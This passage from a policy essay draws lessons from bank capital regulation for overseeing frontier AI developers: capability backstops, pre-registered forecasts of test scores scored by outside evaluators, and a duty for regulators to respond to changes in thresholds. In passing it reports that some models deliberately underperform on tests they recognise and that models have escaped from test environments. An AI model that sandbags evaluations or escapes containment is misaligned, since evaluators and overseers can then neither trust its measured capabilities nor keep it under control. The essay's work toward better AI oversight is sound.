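A backstop can also discourage good measurement. *FRTB internal models in fight for survival*, a Risk.net article, reports that a bank can use up the whole reduction allowed by the output floor through its lending models, leaving it no commercial reason to model anything else. Similarly, if a large AI model needs strong safeguards whatever its test results, a favourable result saves the developer less money, so the developer may put less effort into testing. It would still need tests to find out whether the safeguards worked and whether the model needed stronger ones.

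For that reason the backstop should set only a minimum. If a test shows more danger than the simple rule assumes, the test result should apply. The 2026 US proposal for bank trading would instead let a bank use the lower of its modelled and standardised figures. An AI backstop would also have to be in law, because a developer can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

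This lesson still applies without the data, but only crudely. A compute threshold would burden some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

### Penalise forecasts that prove too low

Regulators raise the multiplier used to set a bank's capital requirement if its losses exceed its VaR too often. A similar penalty for AI catastrophes would almost never apply, and when it did, it would come too late. For AI developers, regulators would need to base the penalty on a substitute outcome that occurs often enough to count.

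Test results are one possibility. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* noted that developers often have to rely on forecasts because they have little historical data. If developers recorded those forecasts in advance, others could score them:

1. Before testing a new model, the developer gives an outside evaluator a ceiling for its score on each of several tests, and states that it is 90% confident in each ceiling.
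2. The evaluator runs the tests.
3. Each score above its ceiling counts as an exception, like a loss above a bank's VaR.

With 40 independent forecasts a year, a developer whose ceilings held 90% of the time, as claimed, would have four exceptions on average. If they held only 75% of the time, it would have ten. Penalizing eight or more exceptions would be a reasonably good test for one year of data, since it would catch the second developer about 82% of the time and wrongly penalize the first about 4% of the time.

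But the 40 forecasts would not really be independent. A model that turned out much stronger than expected could exceed most of its ceilings at once, so 40 tests of one model may provide little more information than a few. Evaluators would learn more from forecasts about many models, including unfinished ones, over several years.

A developer could also avoid exceptions by setting every ceiling at 100%, so high ceilings would need consequences too. If a ceiling reached the capability threshold, the developer could be required to have the stronger safeguards ready before it finished the model. If the model exceeded a low ceiling, the developer could face a compulsory outside review and a delay before release. This resembles the precommitment scheme for banks, except that the penalty would follow a surprising test result, when there might still be time to prevent harm.

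The evaluator has to run the tests because a developer could keep scores under its ceilings by testing badly. Research cited by Mehta also found that some models can deliberately do worse on tests they recognise, which could make a wrong forecast look accurate.

Even honest and accurate forecasts would show only that a developer could predict test scores, not that the tests measured danger. It would be useful for developers also to forecast real failures short of catastrophe, such as how often outside testers would get round their safeguards or how often models would escape from test environments. The Cato Institute's commentary says such escapes have happened. Brundage and colleagues draw the same lesson from engineering, where near-misses often precede serious accidents. But a developer penalised for every near-miss might report fewer of them, so the penalty should depend on the forecast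 error, and failure to report should carry a larger penalty.

### Give the outside recipient a duty to respond

Most of these proposals would send more information to someone outside the company. That would achieve nothing if the regulator receiving it behaved as the OCC did in January 2012, when it received the emails about the CIO's new model and did not ask about them.

The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. It would require the largest developers to retain a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or for a renewable 90 days on a final one. Breaking such an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day. The bill went to House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's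 *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the plan for outside reviews.

The verifier would have to refer the risk to the Secretary, but the Secretary would not have to act on it. The threshold for referral, an imminent catastrophe, is also too high to catch an early warning. A new model that halves measured risk would not meet it, so the AI equivalent of the January emails would probably not reach the Secretary this way.

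A narrower duty would fit that case better. Whenever a change to a test or threshold moved a model from above the threshold to below it, the regulator could be required to accept the change, reject it or ask for more evidence within ten working days, and to give written reasons. Such changes should be rare enough to stand out, unlike the breach notices that JPMorgan sent the OCC in early 2012. This duty would preserve the supervisory discretion that Wills values, since the regulator could still decide that the change was sound.

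The regulator would also need to be able to judge the answer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that oversight can turn into formal compliance unless reviewers have expertise, authority, the practical capacity to act and sufficiently complete information. Having many examiners is not enough, as the OCC's 65 examiners at JPMorgan concentrated on the investment bank. That was more than three times the 15 to 20 staff the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the largest bank groups in 2014.

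*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes supervisors asking managers "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", a habit that might have helped the OCC. It also warns that supervisors depend on the companies to select and organise information, and may come to share the companies' outlook. Its remedies include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and examining the same issue at several companies at once. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, a regulator could compare all of their changes to tests and thresholds.

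Thomas would legally require the industry body to enforce its rules, let the government punish it if it doesn't, and pay for skilled staff with a charge on computing providers. US authorities have shown they can act without such a system. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted them after informal negotiations. But improvised interventions like this don't oblige the government to look at the next warning.
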